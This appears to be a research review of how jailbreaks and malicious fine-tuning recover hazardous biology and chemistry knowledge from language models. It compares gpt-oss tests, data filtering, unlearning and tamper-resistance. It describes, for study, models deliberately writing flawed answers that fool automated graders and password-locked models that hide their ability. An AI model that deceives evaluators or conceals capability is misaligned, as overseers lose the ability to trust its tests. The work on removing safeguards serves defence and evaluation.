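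Long tasks are probably the more realistic case, since making a weapon involves many steps that depend on each other. But a person who asks one question at a time and does the rest of the work can avoid some of the loss of ability, because the model never has to carry out the whole task under a jailbreak.

### Harmful requests may cost more

Both studies assume that a jailbreak reduces accuracy about as much on harmful requests as on the questions used to stand in for them. That may be wrong, because a model can deliberately give a bad answer to a harmful request. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) tested more than 80 models on clearly harmful requests. Each model could refuse, comply, or write an answer that sounded harmful but contained deliberate errors. Many models often gave such flawed answers, although others almost never did.

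The researchers also asked models to write flawed answers of this kind, and the answers fooled all the automated graders they tried. More capable models wrote more convincing flawed answers. Probes of the models' internal signals could still detect the deliberate errors.

Harmless exam questions can't show whether a model spoils its answers to harmful requests. The reworded maths problems might, because the model treats them as harmful and each has a known answer. It is less clear how often models spoil their answers in ordinary use, since the researchers had explained the option to them and given examples. Developers also can't rely on the behaviour, because it varied widely even among models from the same company and the researchers could not explain why.

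In *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models*, Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026) checked answers to harmful requests directly instead of using a stand-in. Their automated grader splits an answer into steps, checks each step against web sources and then checks that the steps are in a workable order. They applied it to answers that four public benchmarks had counted as successful jailbreaks. On three of the four, it rejected between 22.1% and 51.0% of the answers it checked.

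Those figures include mistakes the model would have made anyway, so they don't measure the jailbreak tax. If a model can answer half the questions in a set correctly and still does so under a jailbreak, the tax is zero, even though half its answers are wrong.

The grader also makes mistakes. Of 154 answers in which models had deliberately included errors, it counted 42.2% as successes, while the best of the other graders counted 57.1%. It may also reject correct steps if the evidence for them is hard to find online, and hard-to-find information is what a model's safeguards most need to protect.

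### Should a safety case count on the loss?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe. For a model with dangerous knowledge, part of the argument usually relies on tests by people who try to break its safeguards. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), testers try to get the model to answer a representative set of harmful requests, and the developer plots the number answered against the time testers spend. The developer then adjusts the curves to reflect protections tested separately, such as closing accounts.

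A developer could adjust for the jailbreak tax at the same point by counting each jailbroken answer as less than a full one. Suppose testers get 20 requests answered, and the developer assumes that jailbreaks remove 40% of an answer's value. The developer would then count the equivalent of 12 full answers in the safety case. If an attacker found a jailbreak that didn't reduce the value of the answers, the real figure would be 20, two thirds more than the developer had allowed for.

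Zhu and colleagues advise against relying on the loss of ability unless the developer has measured it for the specific model, jailbreak and task. Their results support this for short questions. An attacker can choose among jailbreaks, so the smallest loss among those that get past the safeguards matters more than the average. The average covers all 28 jailbreaks, most of which don't defeat Anthropic's current classifiers.

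With a jailbreak, Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking scored higher on average than Sonnet 4.5 did without one, on all five sets of questions. If the weaker model could already give dangerous help, the ability lost to the jailbreak would not make the stronger one safe. At best, the loss delays the point at which a jailbroken model becomes dangerous, and the delay gets shorter as the loss shrinks.

The weaknesses in the evidence mostly don't justify discounting a jailbroken model's ability. The researchers kept the best of ten ways of asking, which may make the loss look too small because they needed the answer key to know which was best. An attacker asking about a weapon has no answer key, and the wording that works best on exam questions may not work best on harmful ones. For half of the ten, the researchers also sent the answer options separately in ordinary text, which could help a model that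 had misread the disguised question. A real request would not include answer options. These weaknesses suggest that the true loss is larger than the study reports, but they don't show how much larger, and a safety case needs a figure that will hold against future attacks as well as past ones.

The study also covers only Claude models. Zhu and colleagues expect the general trend to hold for other companies' models, but the 7.7% figure is not a reliable estimate for untested models. The study used fixed jailbreaks, and someone who adapts an attack to a particular model may be able to preserve more of its ability.

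The case for lowering the risk estimate somewhat to account for lost ability is stronger for long tasks, where a 40% loss could decide whether a plan succeeds. But 30 tasks and one way of adapting the jailbreaks are too little evidence for a release decision. A developer who wants to rely on the loss would have to measure it on the tasks that matter, using the working jailbreak that reduces ability least, and measure it again when a better jailbreak appears.

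Even a well-measured loss of accuracy is hard to translate into a level of risk, because nobody has run a trial comparing people who attempt laboratory work with jailbroken answers and people who attempt it with unrestricted ones. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) similarly says that current tests can show how difficult it is to reach a dangerous capability, but that relating this difficulty to overall risk needs more research.

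Measurements of lost accuracy can still help a developer decide which jailbreak to fix first. IT Brief New Zealand reports that Anthropic has proposed a five-level severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks, based partly on how much capability they give an attacker and how broad that gain is. On such a scale, a jailbreak that produces fluent but mostly wrong answers would rank below one that works less often but leaves the model's ability intact.

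## What does fine-tuning achieve?

Fine-tuning can help someone get hazardous knowledge from a model in two ways. Removing the model's refusals gives access to knowledge it already contains, while training it further in a hazardous field is meant to add ability it lacks. Removing refusals takes much less skill and accounts for a large part of the gains that researchers have measured.

### Removing refusals and adding ability

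How much an attacker gains by removing a model's refusals depends on how much the model knew and how often it refused. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* covers 52 open and closed models. On requests that a model should decline, the refusal rates of the most and least cautious models differed by more than 90 percentage points. Removing refusals from the least cautious models would achieve little, because they already answer most of these requests.

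In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) advise developers to estimate how much more dangerous a model becomes when someone removes its safeguards. They cite evidence that this increase grows with model size, probably because larger models know more. The framework comes from Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that releases open-weight models.

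Tse and colleagues warn that fine-tuning on common, harmless data can also erode a model's safeguards by accident, so a company that adapts an open-weight model for its customers should test the model's refusals again afterwards.

Adding ability is harder, because someone has to collect suitable specialist material and recognise mistakes in it. A novice would probably struggle to do this but may not need to, since a skilled team can modify a model once and publish it for anyone to download. The largest open-weight models still need a lot of computing power, which limits who can run a modified copy.

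**Example – Where a gain comes from (invented scores)**

A model refuses 90 of 100 biology questions and gets 5 of the other 10 right, so it scores 5%. With its refusals removed, it answers all 100 and gets 50 right. After further training in biology, it gets 56 right.

The score rose by 51 points. Of these, 45 came from answering questions the model used to refuse, and only six came from the training in biology. Someone who saw only the first and last scores might think the training had made the model eleven times as knowledgeable.

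### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, its researchers tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) describes this work, the most thorough public test of malicious fine-tuning so far. Developers of earlier open-weight models had reported how often the released version refused unsafe prompts, which reveals little about what the model could do after an attacker retrained it.

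The researchers assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, good computing infrastructure, access to specialist data and a computing budget of perhaps several million dollars, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch. They then simulated the attack using OpenAI's own most effective training methods, which few real attackers could match.

The assumed budget is large compared with the cost of training the model. OpenAI reports that training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, that would cost about $4 million. An attacker with a seven-figure budget might therefore be able to afford the computing for a new model, and would mainly lack the expertise to build one.

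The researchers first removed the model's refusals. The modified model refused almost no unsafe prompts and kept its scores on general tests such as GPQA. Nikolić and colleagues had also found that fine-tuning could reverse refusals with almost no loss of accuracy. An attacker who can retrain a model can therefore avoid most of the loss of ability that many jailbreaks cause.

They then trained the model further in biology and let it search the web. The table compares this version with human experts and with a helpful-only version of o3, then one of OpenAI's leading closed models.

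| OpenAI's test | What it measures | Compared with experts | Compared with o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions on biological threats | Detailed written knowledge | Above the approximate expert score of 20% | Below |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | Multiple-choice questions on practical knowledge that is hard to find | Above a strong individual expert (63%), below the experts' most common answers (80%) | One point above |
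| ProtocolQA, with open answers | Finding the error in a published laboratory procedure | Below | Below |
| TroubleshootingBench | Finding the error in an unpublished laboratory procedure | Below | Below |

The model improved most on the long-form questions, where the released version had scored zero because it refused them all. A language model graded the answers against written rubrics, so detailed answers can score well even if their instructions would fail.

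Finding errors in laboratory procedures remained the model's weak point, even though the researchers made a particular effort to improve this skill. For TroubleshootingBench, experts wrote down procedures they had used themselves that were not available online, then introduced mistakes. A strong expert scored 36.4%, and every model scored lower. Taking the most common answer from several copies of the model did not help either.

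Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and to web browsing. Their cybersecurity tests, where the original model had never refused the tasks and browsing seldom helped, support this. Further training raised the model's score on professional hacking contests by less than the margin of error, and no version could break into simulated computer networks without hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor use of time and giving up too soon.

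Training in a hazardous field might improve a different model more. gpt-oss had already been trained extensively in reasoning and tool use, which left less room for improvement, so the researchers expected only targeted gains.

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group, which reviews such tests, concluded that even the fine-tuned model had not reached the High level for biology and chemistry. But the published tests for that category are all about biology, so they provide little direct evidence about chemical weapons. The model also handles only text, which makes it less useful to someone who wants to show it a photograph of a failed experiment.

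### Level with o3 or below it?

In OpenAI's tests, the fine-tuned model scored lower than o3 on three of four measures. SecureBio also tested it on four sets of questions, on which the two models performed about equally on average.

The choice of questions probably explains much of the difference. Two of OpenAI's four tests require the model to find a fault in a laboratory procedure and explain it in its own words, the task gpt-oss did worst. Only one of SecureBio's four sets is mainly about troubleshooting. The others test knowledge of pathogens, methods in molecular biology and rare specialist facts. SecureBio's result is also an average, so a good score on one set can offset a poor score on another.

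SecureBio's virology test had only 101 questions because the testers had to leave out those with images, so a score of 50% has a margin of error of about 10 points. Giving both models the same questions makes the comparison somewhat more precise, but a small difference between them could still be due to chance.

OpenAI's two accounts of SecureBio's findings also differ. Wallace and colleagues describe the fine-tuned model as similar to o3, while the model card places it below o3 "in overall reliability and depth". The card covers more of SecureBio's work, including longer design tasks and manual testing by specialists. Both descriptions may be accurate, since a model could match o3 on short questions and still be less reliable on longer work.

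The card's scores come from the final version of gpt-oss, while Wallace and colleagues tested a nearly finished one. This may be why o3 ranks first on tacit knowledge in the card, whereas they found gpt-oss one point ahead. A one-point difference is too small to matter.

OpenAI had rated o3 below High, so a model as capable as o3 would probably have received the same rating. But o3 had outscored most virologists in their own specialties, and in July 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as High. OpenAI was therefore comparing the fine-tuned model with a system not far below the threshold. If it had rated o3 too low, it could have made the same mistake with gpt-oss.

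### The comparison with other open-weight models

OpenAI also tested whether gpt-oss would give attackers anything that existing open-weight models did not. It compared the fine-tuned version with three leading Chinese models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

The fine-tuned gpt-oss was generally the most capable of the four models, but often by a small margin. On SecureBio's tests, it scored about three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing. It had a statistically significant lead over the other three models on TroubleshootingBench, but so did gpt-oss before the malicious fine-tuning. Another open-weight model usually scored about as well as the released gpt-oss did without browsing. The researchers concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability to what was already available.

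The comparison was uneven because OpenAI fine-tuned only its own model. It tested the rivals as released and used jailbreaks where they refused, which may have lowered their scores. In OpenAI's own tests, the fine-tuned gpt-oss could also browse the web, while the rivals could not. To partly check the effect of browsing, the researchers tested a commercial search product reportedly based on a DeepSeek model.

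OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss but not the rival models, which makes its conclusion about gpt-oss more convincing. Fine-tuning the rivals too would probably have raised their scores, and gpt-oss would then have added even less to what attackers could already get. But the study gives a poor estimate of how dangerous the rivals could become.

A release can also be unsafe even if it is only slightly more capable than existing models. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of open-weight releases, each only slightly better than the last, could eventually reach a dangerous level without any single release standing out. A developer therefore has to consider its model's absolute capabilities as well as its advantage over existing models.

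### How close this comes to the worst case

A fine-tuning test shows that a model can reach at least a certain score, but it can't rule out that someone will get a higher one. It still gives a better estimate of the worst case than prompting alone, which tests only the unmodified model.

Wallace and colleagues say they may have underestimated the risk because they had relatively little specialist training data and gave the model only simple tools. Someone might also make gpt-oss more capable by restoring scientific knowledge that OpenAI had filtered out, although the model did about as well in biology as a similar OpenAI model trained on roughly twice as much biology data.

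OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review its methods. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers marked as most urgent. The review led to TroubleshootingBench, because the reviewers wanted a test whose answers the model could not have seen online.

OpenAI did not adopt an urgent recommendation to give the model several attempts in every test and keep the best one. The company had tried this in part and expected little further gain. That may be right, but without those extra attempts the published scores don't cover everything a patient attacker might try.

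*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also treats malicious fine-tuning as a necessary part of assessing open-weight models. It adds that researchers still don't know how to rigorously estimate the worst case under realistic attacks.

### Open-weight models released in 2026

The gpt-oss result is now old. In April 2026 SecureBio tested pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which outscored human experts on all of SecureBio's question-based tests. The Singapore document cites an estimate that advanced open-weight models lag only several months behind the best closed ones. Open-weight models released since gpt-oss may therefore contain considerably more knowledge, which removing their refusals would expose.

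Tse and colleagues consider fine-tuning tests necessary before a developer releases open weights. They want developers to judge a model by what a well-resourced attacker could get out of it, not by how the released version behaves. They also recommend repeating the affected tests after any important change to a model's training, design or tools, because earlier results may no longer apply.

Z.AI released its GLM-5.3 model in stages, citing its potential for misuse. Selected security partners tested it first in controlled settings, and customers then got access through Z.AI's service. The company published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations, which gave it a chance to find problems while it could still hold the model back. But the order of release doesn't show how GLM-5.3 would perform after malicious fine-tuning. A test comparable to OpenAI's would need separate scores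 for a version without refusals and a version trained further in biology.

### Training services run by developers

Murphy, Bowen and colleagues found in *Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025) that customers could use developers' fine-tuning services to remove a closed model's safeguards while largely keeping its general ability.

A developer that runs the training can check it at several points. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) lists filtering the uploaded data, testing the finished model and screening the requests that customers later send it. Some researchers also propose changing the training itself, such as by adding examples of safe behaviour to each customer's data.

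Microsoft's Azure service uses two of these checks. Microsoft screens the training data and stops the job if it finds content above a set level of harm. It then tests the trained model for harmful answers before the customer can use it.

OpenAI also tests each finished model. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* lists 13 categories of harm, each with its own threshold, and the company blocks a model that fails too many tests in any of them. No category is specific to chemical or biological weapons, although the one on instructions for illegal acts presumably includes them. A model could pass such a broad category even if its few failures were on the most dangerous requests, unless OpenAI gives those requests extra weight.

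Neither checking the training data nor testing the trained model is enough by itself, because harmful data can look harmless and a model that behaves well in a test can behave badly afterwards. Screening later requests and answers is therefore also useful.

OpenAI is closing its self-service fine-tuning platform. It stopped accepting new organisations on 7 May 2026, and on 2 July it ended new training for organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers will be unable to start new training from 6 January 2027. The company gives no reason, so the closure may be unrelated to safety.

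After the closure, customers can keep using each model they have already trained until OpenAI retires the model it was based on. OpenAI will retire GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, two of the last models the service offered, on 14 January 2027. These models are several generations old, so the service had already stopped letting customers retrain OpenAI's most capable systems.

### Training on a safeguarded model's answers

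An attacker may also be able to transfer some of a closed model's ability to an open-weight one. Kaunismaa and colleagues found that training an open-weight model on a safeguarded model's harmless-looking answers closed about 39% of the gap between the two models in one chemistry test. In a separate comparison, harmless data produced a smaller gain (33.7%) than harmful data (50.9%).

The safeguards reduced the gain by about a third in that comparison. A filter that checks only whether each answer is dangerous is unlikely to block a harmless one. The percentages are good evidence that the training added ability, but they don't show that a person could make a weapon with the resulting instructions.

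## Can hazardous knowledge be kept out of reach of fine-tuning?

Fine-tuning easily removes a model's refusals because the hazardous knowledge is still in its weights. A more durable defence has to address the knowledge itself. Developers can leave hazardous text out of the training data, try to erase the knowledge from a finished model, or train the weights to resist later changes. Filtering the data has held up best in tests, but those tests used fairly small models, and someone who has the missing text can easily reverse the filtering.

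### How the three defences work

Pretraining data filtering removes documents on a hazardous subject from the data used in pretraining, the long first stage of a model's training. An attacker then has to teach the subject to the model instead of uncovering knowledge already in it.

In unlearning, the developer trains a finished model further to do badly on hazardous text and as well as before on everything else. One widely tested method, RMU, pushes the model's internal signals towards random values when it processes hazardous text. Another, circuit breaking, redirects those signals so that they no longer resemble the originals. Unlearning costs far less than repeating pretraining, but the change may be shallow, leaving most of the original knowledge in the weights.

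Tamper-resistance training is meant to make such changes last. The developer simulates an attacker's fine-tuning and adjusts the weights so that the simulated attack achieves less. The protection is limited by how well the simulated attacks represent real ones.

### The test in *Deep Ignorance*

The main test of filtering as a defence against fine-tuning is *Deep Ignorance*, by researchers at EleutherAI, a group that develops open models, and the UK AI Security Institute. They trained several versions of a model with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens (words and word fragments).

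The filter had two stages. A program first searched every document for terms common in texts on dual-use biology, and kept the roughly 91% that contained few or none of them. A small language model, trained partly on documents that experts had labelled, then decided which of the rest to remove. The word search took little computing, and because it left only about 9% of the documents to classify, the classifier used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the main model.

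The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document the word search had flagged, about 8% to 9% of the total. Much of this material was harmless. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) report in *Beyond Data Filtering* that the filter caught 98% of the targeted documents, but that only 44% of the documents it removed were targeted ones.

The researchers nevertheless found no loss of general ability in tests of common sense, reading and 53 academic subjects outside biology. They acknowledge that removing so much text could have effects that standard benchmarks miss.

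The researchers tested the models' knowledge of dangerous biology with questions from WMDP. A model could score 46% on these questions by always choosing the longest answer, compared with 25% for random guessing, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version in which the model had to judge each answer separately, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it.

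They then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on related biology text. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps (updates to the weights) on about 300 million tokens, more than ten times what earlier defences applied after pretraining had withstood. Fine-tuning on unrelated text did not raise the filtered models' scores, but it quickly undid circuit breaking. A company that adapts a filtered model for harmless work is therefore less likely to weaken the protection by accident.

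The attack used less than 0.1% as much text as the original training. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* estimates that one such attack would cost less than $100 in computing, if the attacker already had suitable text and the skill to use it. *Deep Ignorance* agrees that anyone able to run 100 training steps could run thousands more at little extra cost.

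The researchers also tried adding false information about biological threats to the training data, hoping to make the real facts harder to restore. This gave no convincing improvement over filtering alone, and often raised the filtered models' scores. They suspect that even false biology made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

### Why halving the biology data did little

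OpenAI cut biology from gpt-oss's training data less drastically. Wallace and colleagues report that the company reused GPT-4o's filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material and roughly halved several biology datasets.

To estimate the effect of halving gpt-oss's biology data, they compared the model with o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data the company had not reduced in the same way. With refusals removed from both, the models scored about the same in biology, so the halving apparently had no substantial effect.

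This result doesn't contradict *Deep Ignorance*, because removing half of the documents on a subject is very different from removing nearly all of them. Scientific facts are repeated across papers, reviews, textbooks and lecture notes, so halving the documents mostly reduces the number of times a model encounters each fact.

**Example – Copies of a fact (invented figures)**

If a fact appears in 20 documents and a developer discards half of all documents at random, about ten copies remain, and the chance of losing every copy is about one in a million (0.5²⁰).

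If a fact appears in 20 documents, a filter that catches 98% of them removes every copy about two times in three (0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67), assuming its mistakes are independent. If the fact appears in 500 documents, the same filter leaves about ten copies, as many as would remain if half of the 20 were removed. Filtering is therefore better at removing rare facts than common ones.

An experiment by Shilov and colleagues also suggests that filtering out the last few documents matters most. They trained small models on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to filter out the Spanish. The models' Spanish improved quickly when even a small share of the Spanish stories got past the filter.

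The comparison with o4-mini was also not a controlled experiment, so other differences between the models could have hidden a modest effect. And because it tested the halving, it provides little evidence about whether OpenAI's filters for weapons-related material worked.

### What outside tests found about the other defences

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) presented a method to stop tampering from undoing a model's refusals or restoring weapons knowledge that had been removed, and described it as the first to withstand its developers' tests. According to *Deep Ignorance*, other researchers later found that the method resisted fine-tuning poorly and made models less fluent and less capable in unrelated subjects.

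More recent defences have not solved the problem. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models, including five with added defences, and could undo every model's refusals while largely preserving its abilities.

Unlearning has also done poorly in comparisons with filtering. Shilov and colleagues removed biology from small models trained on Wikipedia, then measured how much biology text it took to bring them back to the level of an ordinary model. It took 13 million tokens after unlearning with RMU, 85 million after filtering out only articles labelled as biology, and 92 million after also filtering out medicine, chemistry and environmental science.

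In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for hazardous knowledge. They measured how much text it took to restore that knowledge to their largest models by fine-tuning. Models trained without medical documents needed 1.5 times as much text as models treated with RMU, a method for removing knowledge after training. When the filter removed individual medical words and phrases rather than whole documents, the models needed 13 times as much as those treated with RMU.

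The gap between 1.5 and 13 probably reflects how much each filter missed. A filter that judges whole documents will often keep medical remarks that appear in documents on other subjects. The filter in *Deep Ignorance* was designed to remove too much rather than too little, which may explain why it did so well without working at the level of words. Describing a model only as "filtered" is therefore a poor guide to how well it is protected.

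### Larger models

Three studies from 2026 found that filtering had a larger effect on larger models. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights, and filtered out subjects including cybersecurity and nuclear physics. The gap between filtered and ordinary models on those subjects widened as the models grew, but it stayed small on the subjects the researchers had kept.

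They suggest that small models mostly learn how language works, which they can pick up from any text. Larger models learn more specialised facts, which a filtered model can't get from the remaining data.

Rathi and Radford found the same trend in models with up to 1.8 billion weights. When they removed medical words and phrases from the training data, their largest model predicted medical text no better than an ordinary model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing. Removing whole documents had a much smaller effect, equivalent to using about one thirtieth of the computing. The filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions.

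The study of protein models, led partly by the UK AI Security Institute, went up to models with 3 billion weights. The researchers removed viral proteins from the training data and tested how well the models predicted the effects of mutations. From the smallest size to the largest, the filtered models improved 36% as much as the unfiltered ones on viral proteins, but 99% as much on other proteins.

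Restoring the missing ability also cost more for larger models, but the computing cost less than $80 even for the largest protein model. That figure excludes finding and preparing the data, though most of the relevant protein data is public, according to the protein study. A specialised biology model may therefore be easier to restore than a language model whose missing text is hard to find.

Frontier models are much larger than any of these, and the trend may not continue. Shilov and colleagues point to evidence that the number of bad documents needed to influence a model stays roughly constant as models grow. If the same is true of hazardous documents that a filter misses, a larger model needs a more accurate filter because it is trained on more data. Roland and colleagues say they don't know how later training, such as teaching a model to follow instructions, would affect the separation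 between what it knows and what it doesn't.

### Mistakes in the filter

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes filtering as promising but lists cost, errors and damage to data quality as obstacles. It also finds that filtering seems to work better for broad fields of knowledge than for narrow behaviours.

*Deep Ignorance* offers an explanation for that difference. A model can insult someone without any specialised information, so removing abusive text may not stop it. Detailed scientific knowledge comes from a small number of documents and is harder to reconstruct without them.

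Another approach is to let the model learn the hazardous subject in a part of the network that the developer can delete. During training, text labelled as hazardous mainly changes that part. Once that part begins to specialise, unlabelled text on the same subject tends to change it too, so the developer doesn't have to find every hazardous document.

Roland and colleagues tested this with half of the labels missing. The filtered models learned the restricted subjects about as well as an ordinary model would after 85% of its training. Their own model did only as well on those subjects as an ordinary model after 60%, once the removable parts were deleted. Their method can also produce several versions from one training run, such as one with virology for approved laboratories and one without it for everyone else. Filtering would require a separate run for each.

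In the Wikipedia experiment by Shilov and colleagues, a model with its removable part deleted was as hard to retrain as one trained on the most strictly filtered data. The method slowed training on general knowledge by 5% to 6%, which could be expensive for a large developer. Their main model had only 254 million weights.

A filtered model still has to handle questions about what it doesn't know, and might invent dangerous-sounding nonsense. Rathi and Radford found that models trained without medical words learned to refuse medical questions more reliably than ordinary models did, apparently because the filtered models could easily recognise unfamiliar text. Models trained without whole medical documents did worse, refusing ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

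### Which developers filter their models

Several leading developers filter pretraining data for safety, including OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, according to Shilov and colleagues. OpenAI reused its GPT-4o filters for an open model, which shows that it had also filtered data for a major closed one.

It is much less clear how thorough the filtering is. *Deep Ignorance* observed in 2025 that the developers who mentioned it did not say precisely what they removed, how much they removed, or how they checked the result. An outsider therefore can't tell whether a company has removed nearly all material on a hazardous subject or only the most obvious documents.

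"Filtering for harmful content" does not always mean removing hazardous knowledge. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) uses the phrase for a process that removed personal data and sexual or otherwise unsuitable material. The developer plans to add detection tailored to individual harms.

### Looking up or working out what is missing

The main objection to filtering training data is that a capable model could still look up the missing information or work it out from the science that remains in the data.

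Filtering does not stop a model from using text that someone supplies. For *Deep Ignorance*, the researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, which were meant to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract but easy with it. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract, and a search tool could supply such text too. Circuit breaking made models worse at using the abstract, so the two defences complement each other, but this extra protection failed when the researchers both supplied the abstract and retrained the model.

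The researchers reply that if a search tool can find the information, a person could use the tool without the model. This reply is only partly convincing, because a model can explain a paper that a novice would not understand, or apply its findings to a particular problem. It is stronger for information that is hard to find, since someone has to locate it before the model can help.

There is less evidence on whether models can work out what they were never taught. They can certainly learn from small amounts of text. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model trained on English documents, picked up basic French from short quotations in them. But that French was still in the training data, and a better filter could remove more of this kind of text.

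The protein study's results were mixed. When the researchers removed only some families of viruses from the training data, the models did worse mainly on those families, so the models had not readily inferred the missing material from related viruses. But after further training on permitted tasks with non-viral proteins, the largest filtered model closed 63% of the gap to the unfiltered model's original score on viral proteins, and 33% on a separate set of tests. The unfiltered model gained more from the same training, so the filtered one remained behind.

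None of these experiments used a large model that can reason at length, the kind most likely to fill gaps in its knowledge. gpt-oss can reason this way, but OpenAI's comparison with o4-mini tested the effect of halving some biology data, not the filters for weapons-related material. The objection may therefore be right for the most capable models, even though filtering works on smaller ones.

### What delay and cost are worth

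Even if a determined attacker can restore the missing knowledge, filtering may stop people with less skill or money. Finding good training text could be a barrier, though the cost of computing is not much of one.

*Deep Ignorance* cites one harmless collection of research texts and test questions that cost over $200,000 to produce, and suggests suitable data for an attack could cost tens of thousands of dollars and require experts. Hazardous data might be harder to assemble, since few people have the knowledge and fewer would help. But the researchers say nobody yet understands well how the effort put into such data affects the result. An attacker might avoid some of that effort by training on a guarded model's answers. Kaunismaa and colleagues found that this could transfer part of the guarded model's ability.

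For an open-weight model, the delay also lasts only until one capable team restores the knowledge and publishes its version.

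## How do the two routes compare?

Jailbreaks and fine-tuning can have different effects on the same model, and in practice they also tend to give access to dangerous knowledge in different models. Jailbreaks can do this in the strongest closed models, whose weights outsiders can't change, while fine-tuning mostly does it in open-weight models, which are usually some months behind. Researchers have compared the two routes on small models, which helps developers judge how far to trust their own jailbreak tests. No published study appears to have directly compared a jailbroken frontier model with a fine-tuned open-weight one.

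### On the same model

A jailbreak test shows only what the tested prompts achieved, and nobody can try every prompt. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, point out that there are far more possible 20-token prompts than particles in the known universe. Engineers design buildings to withstand several times their normal load, and the researchers applied the same principle to language models by tampering with them, which means directly changing their weights or internal signals. They wanted to know whether developers could use this harsher test to anticipate jailbreaks that nobody had found yet.

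The researchers used eight unlearning methods to suppress knowledge of dual-use biology in an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters. They saved eight snapshots during each method's training and added one model from another team, for a total of 65 models. They tried five attacks that used prompts and six that tampered with the model, and measured how much each raised the score on WMDP's biology questions.

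The original model answered 70% of the questions correctly. After unlearning, the best snapshot from each of the eight methods scored between 24% and 32%, close to guessing. The most effective prompts raised these scores to between 27% and 39%, while the most effective tampering raised seven of the eight to between 57% and 71%. The eighth reached 36%, but its unlearning method had made the model's writing less fluent.

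On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two kinds of fine-tuning did at least as well as the best prompt attack. The UK AI Security Institute then supplied private prompt attacks that most of the researchers had not seen, and fine-tuning did at least as well on 60 of the 65. The evidence is weaker than these counts suggest, because 64 of the models are snapshots from only eight methods. The exceptions also show that fine-tuning gives a cautious estimate of what prompts can do, not a guaranteed upper limit.

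A forecast of future jailbreaks based on tampering results can be far too high. On the model with the best balance of unlearning and general ability, the best tampering attack reached 66%, while the best prompt in this test reached 28%.

On the original model, before unlearning, prompts did slightly better than tampering (75% to 71%). Fine-tuning's large advantage in the study therefore came from recovering suppressed knowledge. The advantage may be much smaller on a model that is only trained to refuse, with its knowledge left intact.

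Che and colleagues also tested whether tampering could predict which models were most vulnerable to prompt attacks. Milder changes to a model predicted this better than the fine-tuning that recovered the most knowledge. Adding tampering results to a forecast based on other prompt attacks modestly raised the correlation between predicted and actual worst cases, from 0.77 to 0.83. The correlations were weaker for the institute's private attacks.

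A smaller test measured refusals on nine models, most of them trained to resist jailbreaks. Fine-tuning again tended to do better than prompts, but nine models were too few to establish whether success with one predicted success with the other. All those in both tests were built from the same 8-billion-weight model, and Che and colleagues warn that other models may behave differently. Both tests covered only the model itself, so the results can't be used to predict how often a jailbreak would get past a separate classifier.

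### Recovering hidden ability

An earlier study, *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024), tested whether fine-tuning can reveal everything a model is able to do. The researchers trained models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. They then fine-tuned the locked models without using the password. Because they had hidden the ability themselves, they knew how much there was to recover.

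A few good examples often recovered most of the hidden ability in coding and maths, but multiple-choice questions needed many more. Examples from one subject often restored ability in others. Poor examples recovered less, however many the researchers used. Greenblatt and colleagues note that this weakens the conclusions of Anthropic's 2024 tests of Claude 3, which relied on examples from an earlier version of Claude.

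The researchers also tried rewarding correct answers instead of supplying examples. This often worked when the locked model sometimes got the answer right by itself, but it did badly in maths, where the locked model imitated a weak model that was almost never right. Fine-tuning tests may therefore underestimate a model that is more capable than the people testing it, because they can't write good examples for it to learn from. That could matter most for novel weapons, where the concern is what a model could add to an expert's own knowledge.

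The study can't show whether jailbreak prompts would have worked as well as fine-tuning. Greenblatt and colleagues made no special effort to protect the locked models against such prompts, and they say that models like these seem a poor fit for testing jailbreaks.

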